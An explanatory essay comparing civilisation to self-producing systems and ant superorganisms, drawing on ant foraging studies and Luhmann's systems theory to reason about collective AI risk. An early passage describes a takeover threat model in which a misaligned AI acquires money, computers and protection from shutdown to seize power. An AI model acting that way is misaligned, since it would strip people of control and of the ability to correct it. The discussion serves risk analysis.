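# Civilisation as a self-producing system or superorganism, and what the comparison tells us about AI risk

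## Self-production, superorganisms and emergence: the ideas and how to test an analogy

Writers have compared human societies with living bodies since antiquity, and since the nineteenth century some have meant the comparison scientifically. Today some sociologists, systems theorists and AI researchers describe global society as a system that produces and maintains itself, or as an organism whose cells are people. They draw on the biology of cells and ant colonies and on complexity science, the study of how many simple interactions produce large-scale order. The comparison raises the questions of whether a civilisation can have tendencies that nobody in it chose, and whether AI changes those tendencies.

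Civilisation plainly has tendencies that nobody chose, at least in a modest sense. People warmed the climate unintentionally by doing things like heating their homes and driving to work, and the warming continued after most governments had agreed that it should stop. The dispute is over whether such a tendency resembles a goal, and whether anything biologists know about cells and ants applies to it.

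People who worry about advanced AI have two dangers in mind. One is that a single misaligned system, meaning one that tends to bring about something other than what people want, seizes power. Money, computers and protection from being switched off are useful for almost any aim, so a very capable AI with a slightly wrong aim might take control from people in order to achieve it. The other danger is harm without a culprit, in which many separate decisions add up to something that nobody involved intended. For example, a firm automates a department because its competitor did, a ministry lets software rank its applicants, and one company's software buys from another's. Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them, is one version of this. Comparisons with organisms bear mostly on this second danger, which is harder to detect by inspecting individual systems.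 A laboratory that inspects its AI before release might catch a power-seeking system, but it could find no fault in any of the systems that together cause harm.

### A network that makes its own parts

The word autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "making", comes from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. Around 1960, Maturana taught medical students in Santiago who kept asking what began when life began and has stayed the same ever since. Listing the usual features (reproduction, heredity, growth) did not help, because one can only know that such a list is complete if one already knows what a living thing is. In *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, Maturana and Varela (1980) proposed an answer. A system is autopoietic if it is a network of processes producing components that meet two conditions: their interactions keep regenerating the network that produced them, and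 they mark that network off as a distinct unit in space.

Maturana and Varela's model case is the living cell. DNA helps specify proteins, some of which are enzymes that help build more proteins, new DNA, fats and sugars. Small molecules produced along the way speed up or slow down the reactions. Fats and proteins also form the membrane, which keeps all these molecules close enough together to go on reacting. The cell therefore makes its own boundary, and production would stop without it. Maturana and Varela exclude a chemical reaction that makes its own catalyst in a flask, because the reaction does not make the flask.

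Maturana and Varela contrast the cell with a car, whose processes don't produce its own parts. A car factory is similar, since it makes cars but builders and toolmakers make its walls and presses. Maturana and Varela call such systems allopoietic, meaning that they make something other than themselves, and add that an observer has to decide where an allopoietic system ends. That is awkward for anyone who wants to apply the idea of self-production to society, because an observer can get a system that seems to produce its own parts by extending the factory's boundary to include the toolmakers, workers, customers and banks.

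The definition has other consequences for the comparison with society. The relations among its components define an autopoietic system, so the components can change, even in kind, as long as the relations persist. Outside events can disturb the system, but its own organisation determines how it responds, a property that later writers call operational closure. For Maturana and Varela, a system is either autopoietic or not, so a society cannot be partly autopoietic. They also hold that "aim" and "function" belong to an observer's description of a machine and do not explain how it works. Their account therefore does not support the argument that a society wants to survive because it produces itself.

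Biologists have made little use of autopoiesis as a criterion of life. The idea has been used more in other fields, above all by the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described society as a self-producing system whose components are communications rather than people.

### The colony as an organism

The word "superorganism" originally described human societies. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer used it in 1885 to argue that they have the properties of organisms, according to Boomsma and Gawne (2018) in *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return*. In biology, the concept goes back to *The Ant-Colony as an Organism* (1911) by the American ant specialist William Morton Wheeler, although the word does not occur there. Canciani, Arnellos and Moreno (2019), in *Revising the Superorganism*, find it in Wheeler's writings of 1920 and 1928.

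Wheeler meant literally that an ant colony is an organism. He defined an organism as a coordinated system of activities that feeds itself, produces others like itself and protects itself from disturbance, and he held that a colony does all three. It keeps itself separate from other colonies. It has a typical size for its species, and some species never get beyond fifty or a hundred ants however much food they have. The queen and the winged males and females correspond to the reproductive cells of an animal, and the normally sterile workers to the rest of its body. If someone takes all the workers from a young colony, a queen with enough stored fat will raise a new brood. If someone removes the queen, a worker may start to lay, but its eggs are unfertilised and cannot give rise to new workers or queens. Wheeler counted this as an incomplete case of the same tendency to replace lost parts,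 which is a generous reading because the laying worker cannot produce the colony's next generation of workers or queens.

Wheeler also refused to explain the colony's unity by a hidden ruler. The queen does not govern, and he rejected both the poet Maurice Maeterlinck's "spirit of the hive" and the immaterial controlling agency that some biologists of the time believed in. But he included human society, along with the ant colony, in his list of real organisms.

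Later biologists disagreed about what the term should cover. In 1989 David Sloan Wilson and Elliott Sober proposed to call any group a superorganism if natural selection between groups outweighs selection among the members inside them. Boomsma and Gawne think this was a mistake and want to reserve the word for colonies with physically distinct castes, in which the workers can never go back to living and breeding alone. By that definition humanity does not qualify, and two founders of modern evolutionary theory had already said so in 1930. Ronald Fisher pointed out that an insect colony resembles an animal's body more than it resembles a human society, because in both the colony and the body only a specialised part reproduces. Julian Huxley complained that nearly everyone who drew morals for humans from ants had drawn false ones. Whether humanity is a superorganism is still open to argument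 if the word is used in its broad sense, to mean a collective of organisms that behaves or evolves as one organism.

### Two meanings of emergence

Emergence occurs when a whole shows a regular pattern that none of its parts has or aims at. For example, a traffic jam can creep backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. Philosophers use the term for two claims, one much stronger than the other, and David Chalmers warns in *Varieties of Emergence* that people who confuse them misunderstand each other. A pattern is weakly emergent if it follows from the behaviour of the parts but would surprise someone who knew only the rules the parts obey. It is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it from the facts about the parts, even in principle.

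The jam is weakly emergent. A computer can reproduce it from the drivers' reaction times and the distances between cars. Often the only way to find such a pattern is to run the process, or a simulation of it, and watch. The philosopher Mark Bedau introduced his notion of weak emergence in 1997 to capture what complexity scientists were studying. Strong emergence is an older idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* quotes C. D. Broad, who wrote in 1925 that some properties of a whole cannot, even in theory, be deduced from complete knowledge of its parts in isolation or in other wholes, though the parts and their arrangement fully determine them. Whether any such properties exist is still disputed. Jessica Wilson's *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence* (2024) argues that both kinds of emergence are possible, though only the weak kind is compatible with the view that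 everything is physical. She finds weak emergence plausible for some complex systems and ordinary objects, and her argument for an actual case of strong emergence concerns free will.

Arguments about AI risk don't need strong emergence. If a harmful tendency of a society is weakly emergent, someone with a good enough model of its members could derive it and might find out which rules to change. Strong emergence would be much worse, because no study of people, firms and machines would reveal where the tendency came from. But even weak emergence makes safety testing harder, because the tendency depends on how the parts are connected, and a tester who examines each AI system by itself doesn't observe those connections.

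### How to judge an analogy

Everybody agrees that a society is like an ant colony in some ways and unlike it in others, so the likeness alone settles nothing. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a way to do better in 1966, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) lays out. Write down what is known about the familiar thing in one column and what is known about the unfamiliar thing in another. Some entries match; these shared features make up the positive analogy. Some are known to differ, and form the negative analogy. Some features of the familiar thing have no confirmed counterpart yet. They are the neutral analogy, and any prediction has to come from there. (The three names are older than Hesse's table and go back to John Maynard Keynes.)

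In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued by analogy for life on other planets. Earth and Mars both orbit the sun, turn on an axis, have at least one moon and are subject to gravity. Earth has life, so perhaps Mars has it too. Life is the feature that had not been checked on Mars. Astronomers have since learned of differences between the planets, including Mars's thin air and the lack of lasting liquid water on its surface. The argument is weak because turning on an axis does not produce life, so a longer list of such likenesses would not have helped Reid much.

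Hesse therefore asked for more than resemblance. The shared features must be causally connected, in the familiar case, with the feature to be inferred, and no known difference may affect what is essential to that connection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both conditions are a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory and guessed that metal points would attract lightning, as they attract laboratory electricity. His guess was right, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the thirteenth. But Franklin also wrote "Let the experiment be made", and an analogy is useful because it can make a hypothesis worth testing.

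The causal condition limits what we can infer about people from ants. Ant colonies and economies both lack an overall planner, but this likeness supports a conclusion about society only if the lack of a planner, rather than the sterility of the workers, gives colonies the property in question.

### Five questions for any such comparison

We can apply Hesse's test to a colony, a company, the world economy or a population of AI agents by asking five questions about it.

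1. What are the parts, and what reproduces them? In a cell the network makes the molecules. In a colony the queen lays the eggs and the workers raise the young. In society the answer depends on the theory. If the parts are people, then families produce them and the economy does not, or only in the loose sense that it feeds them. If the parts are messages, contracts or payments, the claim that society makes its own parts becomes easier to defend, and people become part of its surroundings.

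2. What restores the whole after disturbance? When a honey bee queen dies and there are suitable larvae in the nest, some workers enlarge those larvae's cells, others feed them royal jelly, and the foragers carry on. In the common wasp, as Canciani and colleagues describe, the loss of the queen has workers laying eggs of their own, foraging almost ceases and cannibalism sets in. Two collectives can look equally well organised until something goes wrong. Biologists also disagree about the mechanism. Most of them explain colonies by local interactions and feedback, while Canciani and colleagues argue that in honey bees chemical signals from the queen and the brood regulate the workers from a higher level. Human societies have something of both, in price movements and in central banks.

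3. Where does its apparent goal come from? A system-level goal is a state that a collective tends to reach or restore, whether or not any member wants it. In some colonies natural selection can supply one. Twyman and Gardner (2026), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, model a population of colonies in which only queens reproduce. All selection then acts between colonies, and the change it causes in the average genetic value *p* of a trait is Δ*p* = Cov(*w*, *p*), the covariance across colonies between expected reproductive success *w* and that value. From this they prove a set of links between selection and optimisation. If every colony does as well as it possibly could, for example, selection has nothing left to change; and if selection changes nothing and no rare new variant could spread, every colony is already doing as well as it could. That licenses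 talk of a colony as an agent that maximises its reproductive success. (Where the workers' genes help to determine what the colony does, one of the links guarantees something substantial only if queen and workers are related.) Global society has no rivals of its own kind and leaves no offspring, so its goals, if it has any, must come from elsewhere: from founders, from laws, or from competition among the firms and states inside it.

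4. What happens if machines replace the parts? On Maturana and Varela's definition a system survives a change of materials if the relations that produce its components stay in place. For a cell that is harmless. For a society it might be the whole problem, because people are the parts and also the ones whom the society is supposed to serve. Much of their influence rests on the fact that employers need their work and governments need their taxes. An economy that ran as well without them could be in excellent health by its own measures.

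5. What does the analogy predict that could turn out false? "Society preserves itself" fits growth and stagnation equally well, and even collapse if one calls the collapse a reorganisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a misleading analogy can entrench itself once researchers begin to construct data that conform to it, and a slogan which fits every outcome invites exactly that. A usable prediction would be that, as an institution comes to depend less on people's work, its decisions follow their wishes less closely. Someone could go and look, and find that it is not so.

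## Harvester ants and other colonies: how simple rules produce a colony's goals

Red harvester ants (*Pogonomyrmex barbatus*) live in the deserts of the American Southwest and eat seeds scattered by wind and floods. Foragers lose water to the dry air while they search, and the colony gets water back from the seeds, because the ants' bodies produce it when they break down the seeds' fat. Since the colony has to lose water to get water, sending out many foragers is worthwhile only when seeds are easy to find, and no ant inside the nest knows whether they are.

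Prabhakar, Dektar and Gordon (2012), in *The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information*, explain how a harvester ant colony adjusts its foraging. Harvester ants don't lay scent trails to lead nestmates to food, as many other ants do, because the seeds lie far apart and one ant can carry a seed home alone. The colony only has to regulate how many foragers are out at a time, and returning foragers regulate that number.

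A forager almost always searches until it finds a seed and then brings it straight back. The more seeds there are, the sooner the ants return, so the rate of return is a rough measure of the food supply. The returning ant drops its seed in a narrow entrance tunnel, five to ten centimetres long, where it brushes antennae with foragers waiting to go out. Ants have a greasy coating whose chemistry changes when exposed to the air outside, so a waiting ant can tell by touch that it has met a forager. It is likely to leave if it meets many foragers with food in a short time, and tends to go back down into the nest if it meets few. Researchers tested the role of contact by coating artificial ants with extracts of the chemicals and putting them in the path of real ones.

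### The rule as an equation

Prabhakar and colleagues first tried a simple linear model, in which the number of ants going out depended on how many had come back in the last so many seconds. They had trouble choosing the number of seconds, because foraging rates vary a great deal between colonies, days and moments, and one window does not suit them all. Their second model follows the effect of each ant separately. It divides time into equal slots and keeps track of the rate at which ants leave:

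rate(*n*) = max( rate(*n*−1) − *q* · departures(*n*−1) + *c* · returns(*n*) − *d*, floor )

The number of departures in slot *n* is then a random draw from a Poisson distribution with rate(*n*) as its mean. (A Poisson distribution gives the number of events in a period when they happen independently at a known average rate.)

Each ant that returns with food raises the rate by *c*. Each ant that leaves lowers it by *q*, because the tunnel is crowded and the next ant needs time to move up to where it can meet returning foragers. The term *d* lowers the rate a little in every slot, because ants respond more weakly when some time has passed since the last return. The rate has a floor because a few ants go out even when none has come back for a while. No term stands for the amount of food, the number of ants outside or the colony's need for water.

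Prabhakar and colleagues set *q* to 0.05, *d* to 0 and the floor to 0.01 ants per second. With these values one can work out the colony's behaviour by hand. When the rate is steady, what the departures take off must equal what the returns add, so *q* · departures = *c* · returns, and on average

departures = (*c*/*q*) · returns.

If *c* is also 0.05, one ant leaves for each ant that returns. If *c* is 0.1, two leave.

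If one ant per slot has been leaving and the returns suddenly stop, the expected rate falls by 5 per cent in each slot. After 14 slots it has roughly halved, to 0.49 (0.95 to the power of 14). After 28 slots it is 0.24, and after about 90 it reaches the floor. The model's rates are in ants per second, so we can take a slot to be a second, and the colony almost stops foraging within a minute and a half.

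When *d* is zero, the rate falls only when ants leave, by 0.05 per departure. From a rate of 1, about twenty more ants go out before the rate reaches its floor. If something on the trail were killing the foragers, the colony would lose about twenty more ants, and then one every hundred seconds or so. It would not lose its whole workforce, even though no ant in the nest had noticed any danger. The few ants that still leave at the floor rate also allow foraging to recover. In the model, only a returning ant can raise the rate, so a colony whose rate fell to zero with no ants left outside could never start again.

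### Sixty-two trials in New Mexico

In the summers of 2009 and 2010, Prabhakar and colleagues tested the model on 13 colonies near Rodeo, New Mexico, in a population that biologists have followed since 1985. In each of 62 trials, they filmed the trails for about twenty minutes, and for three of those minutes they caught the returning foragers before they reached the nest. Software counted the ants that crossed an imaginary line on the trail, with an average error of 7.3 per cent.

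When the researchers stopped foragers from returning, fewer ants left the nest. The outward flow recovered, after a lag, once the foragers were let through again. Because the researchers changed the returns themselves, this is better evidence that returning ants affect departures than a correlation would have been. A correlation might appear simply because good weather brings ants home faster and also sends more out.

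The model reproduces the general course of the departures in most trials but fails badly in at least one, even though the researchers chose the best-fitting *c* for each trial. To do this, they fed the observed returns into the model, tried values of *c* between 0.01 and 0.25, ran the model 200 times with each value and kept the value with the smallest error. The relative root-mean-square error (the typical size of the model's misses, with large ones counting for more) averaged 0.602 across trials and ranged from 0.237 to 4.9.

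The simulated ants' departures also followed the returns more closely than real ants' departures did, and the match got closer as foraging got busier. In the real colonies, the corresponding trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Prabhakar and colleagues attribute the difference to factors the equation leaves out, such as the shape of each nest's tunnels, which affects how often ants bump into each other. Weather also makes a colony's activity vary from day to day.

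### From minutes to a whole day

This model can explain only so much because it takes the returns as given, when in fact they depend on how many ants went out earlier. If we include that dependence and assume that every forager returns, a colony with *c* greater than *q* would send out more and more ants until it ran out of them, and one with *c* smaller than *q* would dwindle to the trickle. Steady foraging would need *c* and *q* to match exactly, which would be odd. Yet colonies often forage at a steady rate for tens of minutes or even hours.

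Pagliara, Gordon and Leonard (2018), in *Regulation of harvester ant foraging as a closed-loop excitable system*, built a model of the whole loop. It has three parts. In the first, each incoming forager raises a stimulus *s* by a fixed amount *k*, and the stimulus fades with a time constant τ:

d*s*/d*t* = −*s*/τ + *k* · (incoming ants)

The second part turns the stimulus into departures, using equations that neuroscientists wrote for the firing of a nerve cell. When the stimulus is weak, no ants leave. When it is moderate, the system fires repeatedly, and each spike represents an ant leaving the nest. When it is very strong, the firing stops, which represents a tunnel so crowded that ants get in each other's way. In the third part, the departed ants spend a random time outside, usually short but sometimes long, and then return as the incoming ants of the first part.

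In this model the two flows settle at a common rate without having to be matched exactly. The rate depends on how readily the waiting foragers respond to those that return, which Pagliara and colleagues call volatility. Foraging continues at a constant rate above a critical volatility and stops below it. A small change in how individual ants respond can therefore start or stop a colony's foraging.

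That would explain how foraging changes over the day. It begins in the early morning, after a separate group of workers called patrollers has gone out and returned safely, then rises, levels off and ends in the afternoon heat. The ants do not use up the seeds in their area in a day, so a shortage of food cannot be why they stop. Pagliara and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that ants become less responsive after being outside in hot, dry air, and that the colony's volatility falls as more foragers are exposed to these conditions.

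### Where the goal comes from

A colony that follows such rules behaves as if it were managing its water. It sends out fewer ants when the food they collect is unlikely to replace the water they lose on the trip, and it returns to its former foraging rate after an interruption. This system-level goal is weakly emergent because we can derive it from the ants' responses with a few lines of arithmetic.

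The feedback explains how a colony holds a certain foraging rate, but the reason that rate suits the desert lies in the colony's ancestry. A colony lives for 20 to 30 years, as long as the single queen who founded it, while her workers are short-lived. From the age of about five, it produces winged males and young queens, which mate with those of other colonies. The mated queens then found new colonies. Some colonies cut back their foraging in dry weather much more than others, and these differences last for years, through many generations of workers. Daughter colonies appear to resemble their parents in this, which suggests that the differences are partly inherited.

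In 2013 Gordon reported that colonies that foraged less on dry days tended to have more offspring colonies, and that staying at home on many days did not shorten a colony's life. Someone watching for a single morning might guess the opposite, because the colony with the most ants outside looks like the successful one.

Twyman and Gardner's covariance applies here, with the inherited tendency to cut back foraging in dry air as the trait and the number of offspring colonies as the measure of success. Selection for this tendency requires many colonies, inherited differences between them, and a desert in which some leave more descendants than others, but no ant has to understand droughts.

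Parts of this are open to doubt. Nobody assigned restraint to colonies at random, so the restrained ones may have had other advantages, such as better soil. The evidence for inheritance is that offspring colonies resemble their parents, but neighbouring colonies might resemble each other for other reasons. Pagliara and colleagues do point to a possible physical basis, since recent work connects the differences between colonies with dopamine and related substances in the ants' nervous systems. The case for selection is good by the standards of field biology. It is much better than any comparable case for human institutions, especially for global society, because there is only one.

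Feedback can hold a collective in a state even if that state was never selected for its usefulness. A collective with feedback but no history of selection might maintain a bad state as persistently as a good one.

### Choosing a home without comparing

Ant colonies also appear to weigh alternatives. When a nest of rock ants (*Temnothorax albipennis*) breaks open, scouts search for a new cavity, and the colony usually moves into the best one available, even if a worse one is closer. Biologists had thought this happened because some scouts visit several sites and compare them, or because scouts hesitate longer before leading others to a poor site.

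*A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* (Robinson, Franks and colleagues, 2011) shows that neither is necessary. In its model, each scout has a fixed standard and accepts a site if the quality it perceives, which includes some random error, exceeds that standard. Otherwise it forgets the site and keeps searching. The scouts' standards average 5, the poor nest has a quality of 4 and the good nest has a quality of 6. With the model's values for the random spread in standards and errors, a visiting scout accepts the good nest with a probability of 0.76 and the poor one with a probability of 0.24. Scouts that reject the poor nest keep searching and can then find the good one, so more and more of them collect there. In real colonies, once enough ants are at a site, they stop leading nestmates there one at a time and begin to carry the rest of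 the colony over.

In an earlier experiment with nine colonies, the poor nest was 30 centimetres from the old one and the good nest was 120 centimetres away. Most ants that found the good nest first stayed with it, while those that found the poor one first might stay or move on. Simulated ants following a threshold rule behaved in the same way. The simulation's values for nest quality are arbitrary, so this shows that the rule can produce the behaviour, but not that real ants use it. Robinson and colleagues then put radio tags on every worker in six more colonies and gave each colony one good nest and two poor ones. The results are strong evidence against the idea that scouts compare all the nests and pick the best, though a scout's experience of one nest may still affect its standard for the next.

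If this account is right, the colony compares nests although no single ant does. Someone who examined each scout to find out why the colony moved would find its standards and its decisions to stay or go, but no comparison between nests.

### Trails that lock in

The same kind of feedback can also keep a colony stuck with a bad choice. Many ants mark their paths with pheromone, a scent that attracts nestmates and slowly evaporates. If two paths lead to the same food, ants on the shorter one complete their trips sooner, so scent builds up there faster and attracts more ants, who add more scent. Goss et al. (1989), in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, found that colonies choose the shorter branch of a bridge in this way. But when they opened the short branch only after the ants were already using the long one, the colony mostly stayed on the long one.

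*Ants Can Learn to Forage on One-Way Trails* (Ribeiro, Helene and colleagues, 2009) explains why ants keep using an old path after a short-cut opens. Even if a few workers happen to take the short-cut, their scent is too weak compared with that of the busy old path, and they abandon the new route. Suppose that an ant's chance of taking a path is proportional to the square of the scent on it, and that the old path has ten times as much scent as the short-cut. Then 100 ants take the old path for each one that takes the short-cut. Even if the short-cut is half as long and its users make twice as many trips, the old path gets fifty times as much new scent, so its original tenfold lead grows.

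If an ant's chance of taking a path were proportional to the scent on it, ten ants would take the old path for each one that took the short-cut. Because trips on the short-cut are shorter, the old path would get only five times as much new scent. Its lead would shrink, and most ants would eventually take the short-cut. In both versions, the ants follow the scent and the colony has no planner. Whether the colony gets stuck on the old path depends on how steeply the ants respond to differences in scent, which researchers would have to measure.

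Some species get stuck less easily. Scientific American describes an experiment in which researchers turned the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with rings and rods, into a maze with 32,768 possible paths. They gave 12 colonies of Argentine ants an hour to get through it to food, and about 83 per cent of the colonies succeeded. When the researchers then blocked paths the ants had been using, the ants found others. This is an easier test than opening a better path, because a barrier forces the ants to look for another route.

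Ribeiro and colleagues connected leaf-cutting ants' nests to food with two incomplete bridges, each ending in a drop, so that ants could use one bridge only to go out and the other only to come home. Every cue that normally guides these ants home would have led them back to the wrong bridge. Ants in 22 of 25 nests still learned the circuit, and in a closer comparison of five nests they took about four days to collect as much food as ants with ordinary bridges. They relied on light to find their way. They failed in the dark, and when the researchers moved the lamp to the opposite side, the share of loaded ants that set off in the right direction fell from 76 to 49 per cent. So some ants can learn to override the rules that normally guide them, and models that leave out individual learning will make colonies look more rigid than they are.

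### The ants that walk in circles

Army ants are nearly blind and follow the scent of the ants ahead. *Circular mills* (Hern, 2013) quotes an account of what happens when something disturbs the trail and cuts a group of foragers off from the main column. The foragers keep following one another, the front of the group meets the back, and they run in a circle until they die of exhaustion. *A unique case of circular milling in ants* (Schneirla, 1944) analyses one of these mills on Barro Colorado Island in Panama and discusses another from Wheeler's laboratory.

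In 1921 the American naturalist William Beebe described a much larger mill he had found in British Guiana. It was about 365 metres round and in many places six lines of ants wide. According to Futility Closet's *Round and Round* (2015), most of the ants were carrying eggs or larvae, as they do when a colony moves to a new home. One lap took an ant two and a half hours. The mill lasted two days, so an ant that kept walking would have completed about nineteen laps, or seven kilometres.

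Beebe's mill broke because some ants had become too weak to follow the rule properly, although Futility Closet writes that there is no way to break such a circle. According to the blog TYWKIWDBI (2010), dead ants piled up along the route until a few tired workers strayed from the trail. Others followed them, and the column marched off into the forest.

Army ants in a mill are following a trail, as army ants always do. This normally works because a trail usually leads somewhere that other ants have been, but the trail in a mill records only the passing of the ants now following it. The harvester ants' rule is less prone to this failure. A returning harvester ant has nearly always found a seed, so each return is evidence of food in the desert, and foraging stops when the returns stop. A colony's feedback is dangerous when the signal depends on how many others are responding to it and no longer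 on anything outside. Investors who buy a share because its price is rising are in a similar position to the army ants, although they can also read the company's accounts.

### Ants and people with the same puzzle

Group intelligence is difficult to compare across species, because ants and people rarely face the same problem. But both carry large objects together, so Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) gave them the same puzzle in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*. The solvers had to move a large T-shaped load through three chambers connected by two narrow slits. The T fits through only after an indirect series of turns, and the obvious first move, putting its long end into the first slit, is wrong.

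The ants were longhorn crazy ants, about three millimetres long, and the researchers tricked them into treating the load as food. They worked alone, in groups of about seven and in groups of about 80. People worked on a bigger version, alone, in groups of six to nine and in groups of 26. The Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024) describes how some of the human groups were told not to speak or gesture, and wore surgical masks and sunglasses to hide their expressions. That left them to communicate roughly as the ants do, by feeling how the load moves. They held it by handles that measured how hard each person pulled.

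Ants solved the puzzle more often in larger groups. *My Notes on*, Giancotti's summary of the paper with long extracts, reports that very few single ants ever solved it, small groups solved it about half the time, and large groups always did if they had enough tries. Among people, about 60 per cent of individuals solved it in under 13 attempts, but only about 17 per cent of silent groups did. Groups that could talk reached about 75 per cent, and they spent a good deal of time discussing. The research team's own account, the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, reports that talking groups did as well as the average person and no better than their best member.

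People did better than ants on average. The best ant groups beat only the worst human ones, so headlines about ants outsmarting people are exaggerated. The experiment compares how adding members affects ant and human groups.

Dreyer and colleagues simulated the rule behind the ants' improvement. An ant that has just taken hold of the load pulls towards the nest. After about ten seconds it loses its sense of direction and pulls whichever way the load is already moving. A newcomer can jerk the load about in a small group but not in a large one, so a large group's load keeps its direction, slides along a wall and eventually comes to an opening. The direction in which most of the ants are pulling acts as a short-term memory for the group, and no single ant has anything like it.

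The silent people followed a similar rule with worse results. The force meters showed that a few people pulled first, their combined pull decided the direction, and everyone else quickly joined in. These groups kept trying the most obvious moves, which are wrong in this puzzle. Dreyer and colleagues suspect that people who can't discuss the puzzle pull the way they think others will choose, rather than the way they think best. Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, said in Nautilus' *The Collective Power of Ants* that each person has a different idea of the right sequence of moves, which makes it hard for the group to agree.

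In the institute's press release, Feinerman goes further and says that people call an ant colony a superorganism because it is a family with common interests, and that the results support this view. They support it only in part, because the experiment varied group size and communication, but not kinship or interests. The 26 volunteers presumably all wanted the T to reach the other end, but unlike the ants, each had their own plan and no way to explain it. By Hesse's causal test, then, the feature that matters here is that all the ants apply the same rule. Common descent may matter only because it produced that uniformity, which copies of a single AI model might share without being a family.

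The silent groups behaved more like ants and performed worse, so the experiment doesn't show that people should imitate ants either. Giancotti adds that human groups normally have pen and paper, training and more than a few minutes to think, most of which this experiment took away.

Feinerman explains in CORDIS's *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness* that when ants carry a load across a field of rocks, their collective motion rolls it over the small obstacles, but they would stay stuck in a dead end if they relied on this motion alone. Individual ants that know the way to the nest then pull the load in a new direction, and the rest of the group follows.

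## Luhmann's theory of society as a system of communications

Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998) held that society consists only of communications, and that people belong to its surroundings. This is less intuitive than the view of the Belgian systems theorist Francis Heylighen, who describes people as the cells of a global organism.

In 1986 Luhmann used this idea to argue that modern society is badly equipped to deal with the ecological dangers it creates. His argument is about how a society reacts to warnings, so if it is right, it applies to warnings about AI as well as pollution.

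### How one communication leads to another

*System as Difference* (Luhmann, 2006) defines a system as a difference between an inside and an outside, rather than as a thing. A system keeps drawing that difference through a single kind of operation, which is thought in minds and communication in societies.

In a 1986 essay, Luhmann describes each communication as joining three selections, which he calls information, utterance and understanding. Each is a selection because it picks one possibility out of several. The web page *Extracts from Luhmann* reproduces the essay at length.

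Suppose a woman phones her neighbour to say that the river is rising. The information is that the river is rising, when it might have been falling. The utterance is her decision to tell him, by phone and now, when she could have kept quiet. Understanding happens when the neighbour distinguishes the news about the river from her act of telling him. He may misread the call as a hint to move his car, but Luhmann counts that as understanding too, because the conversation can continue from there. If the neighbour has already hung up when she speaks, there is no communication.

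The neighbour can reply to the information ("How high is it?") or to the utterance ("Why are you telling me?"). He can believe her, refuse to believe her or pointedly change the subject. Every communication leaves the next speaker with a choice like this, and the choice is itself a communication, which leaves another. Both agreement and disagreement keep the process going. Luhmann even remarks that a system set up to produce consensus would soon come to an end.

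Communications are also short-lived. A remark is over as soon as someone has made it, and the next one has to be different, whereas a protein lasts for a while and the cell can replace it with another of the same kind. Society therefore has to renew itself from one moment to the next, and Luhmann argued that nothing outside it could supply suitable communications fast enough. He thought this made self-production easier to recognise in societies than in cells.

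### Minds outside society

Luhmann distinguishes thoughts from communications. A thousand people can privately fear a flood without any effect on society until one of them speaks, and what happens then depends on how others reply. A sentence also cannot place a thought in another person's head, because the listener's mind makes its own thoughts from what it hears.

In *Beyond Ecological Crisis*, an essay on Luhmann and environmentalism, Bergthaller (2018) describes bodies, minds and communication as three kinds of process that form environments for one another. For example, when a poison damages a body, the mind registers pain, the patient complains, and a doctor asks a question. None of these processes controls the next, so the poison does not determine what the patient thinks about the pain, nor does the pain determine what the doctor asks.

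Luhmann believed that society needs people. Structural coupling is a dependence, and a system that is operationally closed in his sense can still need a great deal from outside. He compares society to the brain, which needs a constant supply of blood although blood is not one of its operations. The environment can also destroy a system, but it cannot carry out the system's operations for it.

Luhmann uses resonance as a metaphor for how outside events get a reaction. Bergthaller explains that a singer can shatter a wine glass by hitting its natural frequency, but the same note does nothing to a brick. Living things are selective in a similar way. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll described a tick that registers only rough degrees of light, temperature and the smell of butyric acid.

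On this view, society produces even its own information. *Niklas Luhmann's Communicative Systems Theory Framework* quotes Luhmann as writing that the environment contains data at best. For example, a river's depth of three metres becomes information only when somebody compares it with yesterday's two metres, and that comparison takes place in society.

### Codes

Luhmann distinguishes a system's elements from its subsystems by comparing them to the bricks and beams of a house and its rooms. The elements of society are communications. In many older societies the most important subsystems were families, and the household a person was born into determined their access to nearly everything else. Modern society has function systems instead, each responsible for one kind of matter for everybody.

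Each function system sorts whatever it deals with by its own distinction, which Luhmann calls a code. Law distinguishes legal from illegal, science true from false, the economy payment from non-payment, and politics government from opposition. A code's two values are meant to apply to everything. A court, for example, can consider any event, from a war to a barking dog, but only as legal or illegal.

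Choosing between a code's values requires what Luhmann calls programs, such as statutes in law, which people can change without changing the code. According to the reading notes by Pratschke and Di Stasi (2019), *LUHMANN, N. Ecological Comunication, 1989 (1986) Parte 1*, he separates the two because this allows a system to be closed and open at the same time. It is closed because its code never varies, and open because its programs can take account of almost anything. Suffering, for example, can help a court decide between legal and illegal, but it can't be a third verdict. A judge who pities a sick plaintiff therefore needs a rule under which sickness counts.

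No function system can do another's work. Luhmann writes that science cannot help out with truths in a government crisis. Politicians depend on economic success and act as if they could produce it. Paying for research doesn't make its findings true. A village household could farm, teach children and settle quarrels, and if it failed, other households could still do these things. Modern society has given up that redundancy in return for specialists who notice far more within their own fields.

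In Luhmann's theory, modern society also no longer has a part that governs the rest. Parliament belongs to politics, which is one function system among others. A law can disturb the economy, but firms will respond to it as a cost. Legal theorists who follow Luhmann have tried to work out how far such disturbances can be used to steer other systems.

### Ecological danger

In 1985 the Rhenish-Westphalian Academy of Science asked Luhmann to speak on whether modern society could adjust to ecological dangers. He argued that it could not, and expanded the talk into a book, *Ecological Communication* (1986). In it he examines the economy, law, science, politics, religion and education to find out which aspects of an environmental problem each can register.

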